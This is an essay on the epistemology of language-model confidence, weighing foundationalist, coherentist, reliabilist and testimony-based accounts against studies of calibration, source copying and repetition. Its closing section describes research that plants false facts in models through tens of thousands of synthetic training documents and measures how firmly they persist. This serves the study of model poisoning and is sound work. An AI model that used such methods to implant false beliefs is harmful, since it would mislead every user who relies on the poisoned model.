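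The most obvious stopping points are the sentences in the training text, since a model trained only on text has no other contact with the world. These sentences can be false, but a foundationalist could fairly reply that a starting point can be fallible, just as someone can seem to see a tree that isn't there. Unlike a perceptual experience, though, a sentence is somebody's claim, and its value as evidence seems to depend on how the writer came to make it. The chain would then continue through the writer's reasons, unless, as some philosophers of testimony believe, we are entitled to trust what others say by default. The model also keeps no record of which page each claim came from, so it has no belief such as "this review names Fincher" to start from.

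Other candidates are more secure but less useful. A model processes its prompt directly, so its belief that the user typed "Fight Club" might need no further support. The same might be true of a belief in a simple logical truth, but neither belief is evidence of who directed the film.

A better candidate is an internal sense that an answer fits. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stores a rating of its answer before anyone asks for one, and perhaps the chain of reasons could stop at this rating, as ours can stop at visual experience. The rating concerns the answer itself and comes in degrees, so it could support a number as well as a claim. But Zhao and colleagues found components in smaller models that raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, right or wrong. If the sense of fit came from components like these, it would be a poor place for the chain to stop.

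Laurence BonJour objected to foundations because he thought a perceptual belief is justified only if the believer is also justified in thinking that such beliefs are usually true. The perceptual belief then depends on another belief, so it isn't a foundation. Alston replies that this requirement never ends. If seeing a tree doesn't justify believing it is there without a justified belief that sight is reliable, then the two together shouldn't be enough without a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. Some condition must eventually be enough simply because it holds, and Alston asks why the first one couldn't be. His reply works as a defence of foundations in general, but it doesn't show that a language model has any.

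Some foundationalists have asked for more than a starting point. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." A model trained on reviews, jokes and arguments has little that could count as certain. But Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, argued that evidence need not be certain. In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The cloth looks green, though it could be blue or violet, so the person becomes more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule for passing such uncertainty on to another claim F, when the uncertain evidence is E, is:

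P_new(F) = P(F | E) × P_new(E) + P(F | not E) × P_new(not E)

Suppose you half remember an article and are 90% sure it named Fincher as the director of a film. If you were certain it did, you would be 93% confident that Fincher directed the film, and if you were certain it didn't, you would be 13% confident. Your confidence should then be 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.1, which is 0.85. The rule requires 0.93 and 0.13 to stay the same when your confidence about what the article said changes.

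Training a language model is more like looking at the cloth by candlelight than learning facts for certain. Each passage changes the weights slightly, and none becomes a fixed premise. The comparison has a limit because Jeffrey's rule takes the 90% as given. The rule answers Lewis's demand for certainty, but it doesn't explain what justified the 90%.

### Beliefs that support one another

Coherentists think a belief is justified when it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together and support one another. The claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club* fits with what the actors have said about the filming and with his later career, and these facts fit with many others. A model trained on trillions of tokens might seem likely to have such a system.

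The standard objection is that consistent fiction also coheres. A model trained only on a carefully written fantasy series could answer questions about the story's kings and wars with perfectly coherent degrees of confidence, even though none of them were real.

An early experiment on coherence in language models illustrates the problem, although Betz and Richardson (2023) ran it to find out whether models could have rational degrees of belief (*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*). They used T5, a type of model that predates ChatGPT, and trained 60 copies from scratch on texts in an artificial language. The language could express only the order of 200 objects, in sentences meaning "a comes before b" or "a comes after b". For each copy, a program simulated 15 authors who together wrote 100,000 texts. The authors shared part of a randomly drawn ranking of the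 objects, and each had further opinions of their own. Betz and Richardson measured a model's degree of belief by hiding the word for "before" or "after" and reading off the probability the model gave to each.

The models' confidence in a sentence and in its opposite added up to about 1, but some models broke the rule of transitivity in more than 15% of cases, even though each author they learned from was consistent. If a comes before b and b before c, then a must come before c, so confidence in the conclusion should not be lower than the product of the confidences in the two premises. Betz and Richardson suggest that a model combines the authors' opinions sentence by sentence, which can lead to contradictions, just as a committee can make contradictory decisions when it votes on each sentence separately.

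The models then went through 300 steps of self-training. At each step, each model wrote texts starting from things it strongly believed, and software selected sentences from the texts the model rated as most probable. The model then trained on these sentences and some of the original texts. The models' degrees of belief became much more coherent. Betz and Richardson then introduced a statement that contradicted the shared ranking. The models came to believe it fully, and if self-training continued, they adjusted their other beliefs roughly in line with the laws of probability. Without self-training, the new statement left their beliefs badly incoherent.

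The experiment showed that training on text can produce fairly coherent degrees of belief, at least in a very simple language. But the ranking was random, so no fact about the objects could make the texts true or false. The models became more coherent largely by training on their own writing, which contained no new information about anything outside the texts. They also adjusted to a new statement that had no more basis than the old one. Betz and Richardson left it to future research to test whether such models could become well calibrated to a ground truth.

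Coherentists can reply that fiction coheres because somebody made it cohere. If witnesses who have never met tell the same detailed story, the best explanation is usually that the story is true. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the witnesses being independent, which coherence alone doesn't establish. The simulated authors, for example, agreed about part of the ranking because the program had given them all the same random order.

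Coherence is an even weaker defence of the number. A model that is 85% confident that Fincher directed the film and 15% confident that he didn't is coherent, but it would be just as coherent at 60% and 40%. Its other beliefs can narrow the choice. If it is 95% confident that the reviews name Fincher, and 90% confident that he directed the film if they do, it can't coherently be less than 85.5% confident that he directed it. But someone can then ask where the 95% and the 90% came from.

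### Reasons without end

Infinitists, most notably Peter Klein, think that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. One objection, made by Lewis, is that if each claim is only probable given the next, we have to multiply the probabilities, so confidence approaches zero as the chain grows. With 0.9 at each step, it falls to about 0.35 after ten steps. Bertrand Russell independently made the same argument in 1948.

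Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, saw that the multiplication mistakenly leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it fails. For example, Fincher might have directed the film even if the review that says so is unreliable. Russell admitted the error in a letter, but Lewis doubted that correcting it would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could lead to any value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg have since proved it.

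Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next reason in the chain holds and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that the same goes for each reason after it. Then:

P(claim) = 0.9 × P(reason) + 0.2 × (1 − P(reason)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(reason)

The probability of the reason depends on the next reason in the same way, so we can substitute the formula into itself again and again:

P(claim) = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.7³ × 0.2 + …

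The terms shrink fast enough that the sum converges to 0.2 / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.667. In general, if the two probabilities are α and β, the claim's probability is β / (1 − α + β). We can calculate this even though no reason in the chain is certain, and without first assigning any of them a probability on its own.

If we stop after a finite number of steps, we still need the probability of the last reason, but it matters less as the chain gets longer. Each further step matters only 0.7 times as much as the one before. *Conditionals All The Way Down*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the same result as a range for the claim's probability that narrows with each step. The low end assumes that the last reason is certainly false, and the high end assumes that it is certainly true.

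| Steps in the chain | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

This helps with another objection to infinitism, that nobody has time to give infinitely many reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest deciding in advance how much precision we need and stopping once we have it. After ten steps, the range is less than three percentage points wide, whatever reasons come next. The number of steps needed depends on the numbers used. With 0.95 and 0.45, three intermediate reasons narrow the range to about six points, but with 0.99 and 0.04, it is still a little wider than that after fifty.

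The last reason in a chain loses influence slowly when each claim is almost certainly true if the reason for it is true, and almost certainly false otherwise. If each claim has a probability of 0.999 when its reason is true and 0.001 when its reason is false, the last reason keeps 98% of its influence after ten steps. If the probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, it keeps all its influence, and an endless chain doesn't determine a probability for the first claim. A series of websites that copy from one another comes close to this case, because the tenth names Fincher only if the first did, and more copying would not make the original source less important.

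The most serious objection is that the conditional probabilities need support too. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 alone determined the result. If we raise 0.9 to 0.965 and leave 0.2 unchanged, the result rises from 0.667 to 0.85. So anyone defending 85% over 67% has to justify using 0.965 rather than 0.9.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities can come from observation and experiment. In their main example, biologists want to know whether a bacterium has a certain trait. They can count how often bacteria have the trait when the mother cell has it and when the mother cell lacks it, and then work backwards through the generations. A fairy tale about an inherited magical power could have the same structure, but nobody would have measured how often mothers pass the power on. Further chains of reasons can also support the conditional probabilities. A critic could say that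 these probabilities now serve as foundations, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't want to argue over the label.

Their reply works better for biologists than for a language model. A model that learned only from text has done no experiments on how often reviews are wrong. Any figure it has for this comes from that text, perhaps from someone who did check, but the user was asking partly whether the text is right about such things. The mathematics shows that Lewis was wrong to think that a chain without a starting point that is certain must reduce confidence to nothing, but it doesn't determine which conditional probabilities to use.

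### A process that tends to get things right

Reliabilists end the chain with a fact about how the belief came about. Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman noticed that the processes we think of as justifying beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. If the process starts from other beliefs, as reasoning does, those beliefs must also be justified, and the process must tend to lead from true beliefs to true ones. Tracing a belief's history eventually leads back to processes that don't start from beliefs, such as perception.

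The believer doesn't have to know that the process behind the belief is reliable, or have any opinion about it. This account can therefore apply to a language model, which can't inspect its own training. If training on text tends to give a model true beliefs about films, its belief about Fincher can be justified even if the model makes up every explanation it offers.

Goldman's proposal concerns beliefs that are true or false, so it has to be adapted to degrees of confidence, most naturally by calling a process reliable if its confidence is well calibrated. But calibration can't be sufficient, because the one-line program that always prints "80%" can be well calibrated too. The confidence should also respond to whatever makes one answer more likely to be right than another. A reliabilist also has to say whether the relevant process is answering questions in general, only those about films,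 or something narrower, since each may have a different success rate.

BonJour thought that reliability was not enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is, or that clairvoyance is possible. He simply finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Most people feel that his belief is not justified. A language model that has never been tested, and whose answers simply come out with a confidence number attached, seems to be in much the same position.

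One reliabilist reply is that we judge beliefs by a mental list of processes we have learned to trust or distrust, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones we distrust. This explains our reaction to Norman, but it doesn't help much with language models, which are too new to have a settled place on the list. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on conscious reasoning must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power seems to fail this condition because we tend to imagine that it appeared suddenly, perhaps after an accident. A trained network might meet it if its fixed architecture counts as an innate constraint, though Lyons was writing about human minds.

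A harder case for reliabilists involves two models with the same architecture and weights, trained on the same text. The text is mostly true in one model's world and mostly false in the other's, perhaps because someone invented the films, reviews and interviews to deceive readers. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, both models answer "David Fincher" with 85% confidence. According to simple reliabilism, only the model whose text is mostly true is justified, even though both responded to the same text in the same way.

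This is a version of the new evil demon problem. In the original, a demon gives people experiences just like ours, but all of them are misleading. The victims seem as reasonable as we are, so it is odd to call their beliefs unjustified.

Reliabilists have several replies. Juan Comesaña, building on work by Ernest Sosa, suggests that "justified" has two readings. The victims' way of forming beliefs is reliable if we judge it by our world but not if we judge it by theirs. Others say the victims are not justified, though their beliefs may have some other merit. Timothy Williamson, for example, argues that a person's evidence is what the person knows. The victims know less than we do, so they have less evidence, even though everything seems the same to them.

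Comesaña's two readings fit the models fairly well. The two models deserve the same verdict on whether they made good use of their text, but different verdicts on whether anyone should rely on their 85%. We also have less reason to insist on equal treatment for the models than for people. The demon's victims seem justified partly because they are doing their best with vivid experiences, and it isn't clear that a language model has experiences or tries to believe what is true.

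In a third world, the text might be right about directors only 60% of the time. An identical model would still give 85% as its confidence, and would be overconfident. The weights are the same in all three worlds, so nobody could tell which world a model was in by examining the model alone.

### Checking a source against itself

If reliability justifies the 85%, the user will want to know whether the process is reliable, and the regress may start again. Alston shows that the obvious way to answer, by checking the track record, is circular even for human perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, and I want to know whether your eyes can be trusted. I can look for myself or check photographs from a camera, but at some point somebody has to use their senses. If I collect many such cases and find that 97% of perceptual beliefs were true, I will have relied on perception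 to show that perception is reliable.

Alston uses the term "epistemic circularity" for arguments like this one, which rely on perception to show that perception is reliable. He distinguishes it from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Here the premises are about goldfinches and trees, and only the conclusion is about whether perception is reliable. If perceptual beliefs are justified whenever we have no strong reason to doubt them, the premises can justify the conclusion without anyone first establishing that perception is reliable. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts their senses, because that person won't accept the premises. Alston also concludes that we can argue for any one of our assumptions only by taking others for granted, so we can never finish defending them all.

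Critics think this makes justification too easy to get. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge although she has never checked whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If the gauge does work, simple reliabilism seems to count every step as justified. Yet Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge works, because a broken one would have passed in the same way.

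A language model could certify itself in a similar way. Suppose it answers a thousand questions with 85% confidence, then marks its answers by answering each question again. The score would measure how often the model agrees with itself. If it repeated every answer, it would give itself full marks, and 85% would seem too low. But Meyer and colleagues found that models can repeat their mistakes.

A reasonable response is to require that a check be able to reveal an error, which Roxanne's could not. The model's check can, because if the model names Fincher one time and Coppola the next, at least one answer must be wrong. But agreement between its answers can't show that the model is reliable. Perception does better because it includes several partly independent sources. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so touch can correct sight. Many assistants can now also run programs, examine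 images and search the web, which gives them more ways to find out that an answer is wrong, although web pages may contain the same errors as the training text.

These checks don't remove the circularity for people or for models. If the two identical models checked their own answers, they would get the same results, and so would people who wrote an answer key from the same false text. A demon could likewise make touch agree with sight. So circularity alone is no reason to trust a language model less than our own eyes.

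The better reason is in Alston's condition that we have no strong reason for doubt. Eyesight in good light usually meets this condition, but a model's stated confidence often doesn't, since the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average. Someone who knows this can't take an 85% on trust and needs a check from outside the model, even if trust is the right place to start with perception. The film's credits would be enough to check the claim about Fincher, but not the 85%, because a single right answer is consistent with 60%, 85% and 99%.

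## Is training text good evidence about the world?

Most people who know that Fincher directed *Fight Club* learned it from what others said or wrote, as a language model does. Philosophers call this testimony, and they disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on it. A model has trouble meeting either side's conditions.

### When to take someone's word

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think that we may believe a speaker only if we have positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, many of them want to rule out gullibility. Without this requirement, we could justifiably believe a random blogger just because we had no particular reason for doubt. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is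 reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

The condition is hard to meet because it rules out further testimony. As Graham points out in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, if one person's word is in itself no reason to believe something, a second person's word that the first is trustworthy is no reason to believe the first. A model trained only on text could cite many pages that call film encyclopedias accurate, but those pages are testimony too.

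The model does have a few other reasons to trust some texts more than others. If it can add, it could check the sums in its training text and find that textbooks usually get them right and forum posts get them wrong more often. But this is a poor reason to trust textbooks about films. Elizabeth Fricker similarly objected to global reductionism because testimony is not all of one kind. Your friends, for example, are probably very reliable about what music they like and less reliable about politics.

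People have an advantage here because they can check some of what speakers tell them by looking. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and see it, and after a few such visits you have reasons to believe him that don't depend on anyone's word. Nobody has time to do this for history or medicine, which is a standard objection to global reductionism, but most of us have checked enough to know which of our acquaintances exaggerate. A text-only model has made no such checks, and its weights don't store a list of who said what, so it can't build up a record for each speaker. It can, however, use a record included in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other agents based on past interactions.

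Reductionism may be too strict. Three-year-olds haven't checked their parents' reliability, yet it seems reasonable for them to believe what their parents say. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, therefore think we are entitled to believe what others say unless we have reason to doubt it.

Training text gives a model many grounds for doubt, so that condition may be harder to meet than it looks. Pages contradict one another, and many contain warnings against believing what you read online. The entitlement also covers only what a speaker presents as true, and training text mixes reference works with novels and jokes. A claim that nobody disputes, such as Fincher's credit, might still qualify. Some non-reductionists add that the hearer must watch for signs of unreliability, and it would take experiments to find out whether training makes a model do this.

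Critics of non-reductionism, the view that you can justifiably believe testimony unless you have reason to doubt it, describe a notebook dropped by aliens. It seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would be irrational because you know nothing about who wrote it. At the start of training, a model is in much the same position with every page. By the end, it has processed a vast number of texts and can compare them, which helps if their writers didn't copy from one another.

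Even if default trust permits us to believe what we are told, it doesn't determine how confident we should be. Graham defends a weak version, in which someone's word always gives some support but not necessarily enough to justify belief on balance. This suits degrees of confidence better, but it doesn't specify how much support. A reliabilist has a more definite answer. Graham notes that, on this view, scientists have to find out whether relying on testimony leads to true beliefs. For a language model, they would have to find out how often each kind of text is right and whether the model's confidence varies accordingly.

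### Whether the words refer to anything

Testimony can only inform someone who understands it, and some critics deny that a text-only model understands anything. In 1990, Stevan Harnad set out the problem that a system that learns symbols only from other symbols seems to have no way of connecting any of them to the world. If so, "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" expresses no claim when a model produces it, and the stated 85% confidence has no claim to apply to.

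Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with a very intelligent octopus. It listens in on two people who telegraph each other from separate islands, until it can imitate one of them. Then one of the two invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

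Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that a connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's internal states, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. Representation doesn't always need such a chain. A drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the reading can represent the storm although neither causes the other.

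Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. An experiment with the board game Othello gives some evidence that models can recover something hidden. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. Probes trained to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that many models now learn from images as well as text, so the objection wouldn't apply to all of them.

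These replies seem strong enough for names like Fincher's, since most people who use the name have never met him either and can still talk about him. The octopus case is less clear, and Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent. The Othello result is a favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board position exactly. Film reviews don't settle who directed a film in this way, because the reviewers could all be wrong.

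A causal connection also doesn't make a claim accurate. Fincher would be causally connected to the model even if the reviews had credited him by mistake. The replies give the model something to be confident about, but they don't justify 85% confidence rather than 60%.

### Whether a model judges at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that models form no beliefs and only produce what looks like judgment. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find a "fault line" between humans and models at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which nothing separates true continuations from false ones. They call the result "Epistemia",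 a condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of evidence, and say it persists even when the answers are accurate and calibrated.

The random walk fairly describes how software samples tokens, but not how the model computes their probabilities. Those probabilities could depend on a great deal of structure, as they seem to in the Othello model. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of treating such a description as a full explanation the redescription fallacy.

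The claim about metacognition is easier to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models lack it entirely and that phrases such as "I'm not sure" are linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals. The stored rating that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma contradicts this, at least for that model, and so does the accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found in another. The more modest claim that models make poor use of such signals would fit the evidence much better.

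The evidence on causality is mixed. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), models made changes in two engineering tasks, compiler optimization and the tuning of training settings, and explained why the changes should work. When measurements revealed little about the causes, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When measurements revealed more, the explanations were right more often, by 30 points. A system that only reproduced plausible phrases would have had trouble identifying the causes in the second case. But the first case is a good reason not to accept a model's explanation of its 85% confidence just because the explanation is coherent.

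Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry that users receive a finished answer without judging it themselves. People who look something up in an encyclopedia do the same, and we don't usually fault them for it. But they know whose word they are taking, while a model merges many sources into one answer and may not be able to identify them.

### How people and models arrive at an answer

Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but few have worked through the proof. In an AI Alignment Forum essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, the AI researcher Owain Evans suspected that a language model is usually in the same position when it answers without first reasoning in writing. In his view, it gives the answer found in human texts that bear on the question and resemble the sources that led to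 truthful answers in post-training. If someone asks for the evidence, the model may explain it well, even though the explanation didn't cause the answer.

Models are in this position more often than people because they recall far more facts. Evans adds that models may be less aware of why they make a particular assertion. When a model reasons step by step before answering, the reasoning is more likely to influence the answer, though it doesn't always.

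In an account he presents as partly speculative, Evans suggests that models combine many people's answers rather than simply repeating one person's, and that they give more weight to answers that are relevant and come from the kinds of source that tend to be truthful. This loosely resembles averaging forecasts, where the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. In a simplified version of the account, each memorized document counts as a vote on the answer, with more weight given to documents that resemble the question. Evans considers this version inaccurate because models can also solve elementary mathematics problems that no document contains.

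If something like this is right, a model might state 85% confidence because documents naming Fincher hold about 85% of the weighted vote. But a share of the vote is not a probability of being right. Voting works well when the voters' mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out, and Evans notes that it fails when nearly everyone's answers are poor.

### Three reports, or one report three times

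Suppose you begin with even odds on whether Fincher directed the film, and a review is four times likelier to name him if he did than if he didn't. If several reviews are independent, we can multiply:

odds after the reports = odds before × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

Three independent reviews therefore justify a confidence of 64/65, or 98.5%. But if the second and third reviewers copied the name from the first, their agreement adds nothing, because they would have copied it whether or not it was right. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, which justifies a confidence of 80%.

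Real cases often fall in between, because some people check before they copy. If an editor would reprint 90% of accurate reports and 60% of inaccurate ones, each reprint multiplies the odds that a report is accurate by 1.5. If one review gives odds of 4 to 1, two such reprints raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

A reader may also not know whether the reviews are independent. Suppose a review names Fincher 80% of the time if he directed the film and 20% of the time if he didn't, and the three reviews are equally likely to be independent or copies. The probability that all three name him is (0.8³ + 0.8) / 2 = 0.656 if he directed it, and (0.2³ + 0.2) / 2 = 0.104 if he didn't. The justified confidence is 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.104), or about 86%.

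| What lies behind three matching reports | Odds | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviews | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| One review and two reprints by editors who check | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Equal chance of independence or copying | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| One review and two automatic copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The 86% is closer to 80% than to 98.5% because copies always agree, so agreement among three reviews makes copying more likely. The same reviews, word for word, could appear in every row of the table, so someone defending 85% would need to know how the reviews were produced. But training rewards a base model for matching how often text makes a claim, whatever the reason for the repetition. Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, but this won't catch every press release that a journalist has rewritten.

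Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models treat copies in a prompt. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named a fictional source. Schuster and colleagues measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users.

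Repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt included the same social media user's table twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users produced only a slightly larger shift, of 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was just 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table.

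The models responded mainly to the repeated text, which is nearly the reverse of what the calculation recommends. A second user who agrees should add some weight because they might be an independent witness, but a second copy of the same user's table should add none. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Fine-tuning the smaller Gemma 3 4B and prompting it to consider credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79%. These results concern text in a prompt, and learning from training text might work differently.

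### Other defects of text as evidence

Errors can also spread without anyone copying a particular page. Many people remember a character in *Casablanca* saying "Play it again, Sam", though nobody in the film says it. People who make this mistake separately may share a cause, such as hearing the line in conversation, so their reports are not independent in the sense required for the calculation. If a mistake is common enough, people can be more likely to report a claim when it is false than when it is true, and each further report should then lower our confidence in the claim. A model can still get such cases right because popular errors attract corrections. If post-training favours careful sources, a few pages that discuss the misquotation may outweigh many that repeat it.

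Training text may come without a label identifying its author or whether it was meant seriously, so its origin is often unclear. Style gives some clues, since fan fiction rarely reads like an encyclopedia, but a deadpan joke can look like advice. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Google's AI search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks, apparently because the model treated jokes from Reddit and the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as serious. The model had found those pages by searching, so it had more information about their origin than training usually provides.

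People also choose what to write about. Newspapers report plane crashes but say little about safe flights, so the share of news stories in which a plane crashes is no guide to the risk of flying. This affects statements about how often things happen more than statements about who did what. Text is probably a good guide to who directed *Fight Club*, but a worse guide to how often reviewers name the wrong director, because people write about such mistakes only when somebody notices them. Justifying 85% confidence rather than 60% requires knowing that kind of frequency. Training text also contains fewer reports on obscure subjects, and when a fact appears only once, a model has no other report to compare it with.

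Some text was right when it was written but is wrong now. Pages written over decades name Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea, and moving the government to Ciudad de la Paz doesn't update them. Even if their authors were all honest, careful and independent, counting the pages would still give the wrong answer. A model's confidence should depend on when each page was written and how likely the fact is to have changed since.

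A growing share of new text comes from language models. If a model has learned about Fincher from film reviews, an article it writes about him adds no independent evidence, and its new wording makes it harder to recognise as a copy. Betz and Richardson's experiment showed that models can become more coherent by training on their own writing, without learning anything new about the world. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given conflicting passages favoured those written by a language model. If something similar happens in training, a model could give extra weight to an earlier model's mistakes.

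### Whether models weigh sources by reliability

A model could compensate for many of these defects by giving more weight to reliable sources. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes a distinction from a 2026 benchmark called Learn2Discern, between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment.

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that the second problem was common. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopædia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. In one test, they gave each model a question and a set of documents. Only one document answered the question, and it was untrustworthy. They instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say it didn't know if it lacked reliable information. Every model still gave the document's answer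 more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, even though all of them could identify the better sources when asked.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, which suggests that they can distinguish reliable from unreliable sources but tend to use an unreliable answer when it is the only one available. Models that reason before answering did better in all the tests, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family. The best models in the study, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and later models may do better.

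Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how evidence affects the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o state. They gave the models science questions with evidence that contained the right answer, and varied whether it came from a reputable authority or something like an anonymous post. Both models stated higher confidence with the better source, as they should. But when Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 misleading evidence on mathematics problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it still averaged 88% while only 17% of its answers were right.

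These experiments put the sources in the prompt, where a model can use their labels directly. A source's reliability can affect what the model believes afterwards only if it matters during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, proposed that models might learn during training to take more from documents that look trustworthy.

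Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found no strong effect of this kind. They trained models on several versions of documents that supported a false claim. The people and institutions mentioned were real and well known in one version, fictional in another, and absent from a third. This made no difference to how far the models accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

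The result doesn't rule out the earlier proposal. In each run, the documents all agreed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a reliable source contradicts an unreliable one. Reliability might matter more in ordinary training text, where such sources often conflict.

### False facts planted in training

The same experiments show how firmly a model can hold a claim that no evidence supports. Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious nonsense. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one fact at a time. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of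 350°F (about 175°C).

The models also tended to rely on the false temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the beliefs persisted after a warning that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length, and found that more reasoning made almost no difference. The model sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on 450°F.

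Implausible claims were harder to plant. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the false law in physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability a model assigned to the false answer before training predicted well how successfully that answer could be planted. Background knowledge therefore offers some protection against implausible claims, but much less against believable errors such as crediting the wrong director.

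The beliefs usually began to appear after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. Paraphrases of the original description changed the answers to direct questions about as well as varied documents did, but were worse at getting a model to apply the claim elsewhere.

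By the earlier calculation, the 40,000 documents should count as at most one report, because they all came from a single description, and that description was made up. The model could not detect their shared source, because the articles and textbooks seemed to come from independent authors.

Telling a model a false fact in its prompt had a shallower effect. The model used the claim in relevant tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to close this gap by training a model on documents about many false facts. Each document began with its fact in a marked section. The model then treated new facts in that section more like things it had learned in training, though on some tests this worked less well than training on each fact separately. The rate of belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew.

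Slocum and colleagues' experiments show what a model does once it has absorbed a false claim, but not how much planted text it would take to get the claim absorbed in an ordinary training run. They added the claims to a finished model in a concentrated burst, and half the documents in their training sets supported the false claim. Their 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens, which would be roughly three in every million of the 7.1 trillion tokens used for Instella-MoE's main training. The experiments therefore don't show that anyone who publishes a few thousand false pages can change what the next model believes.

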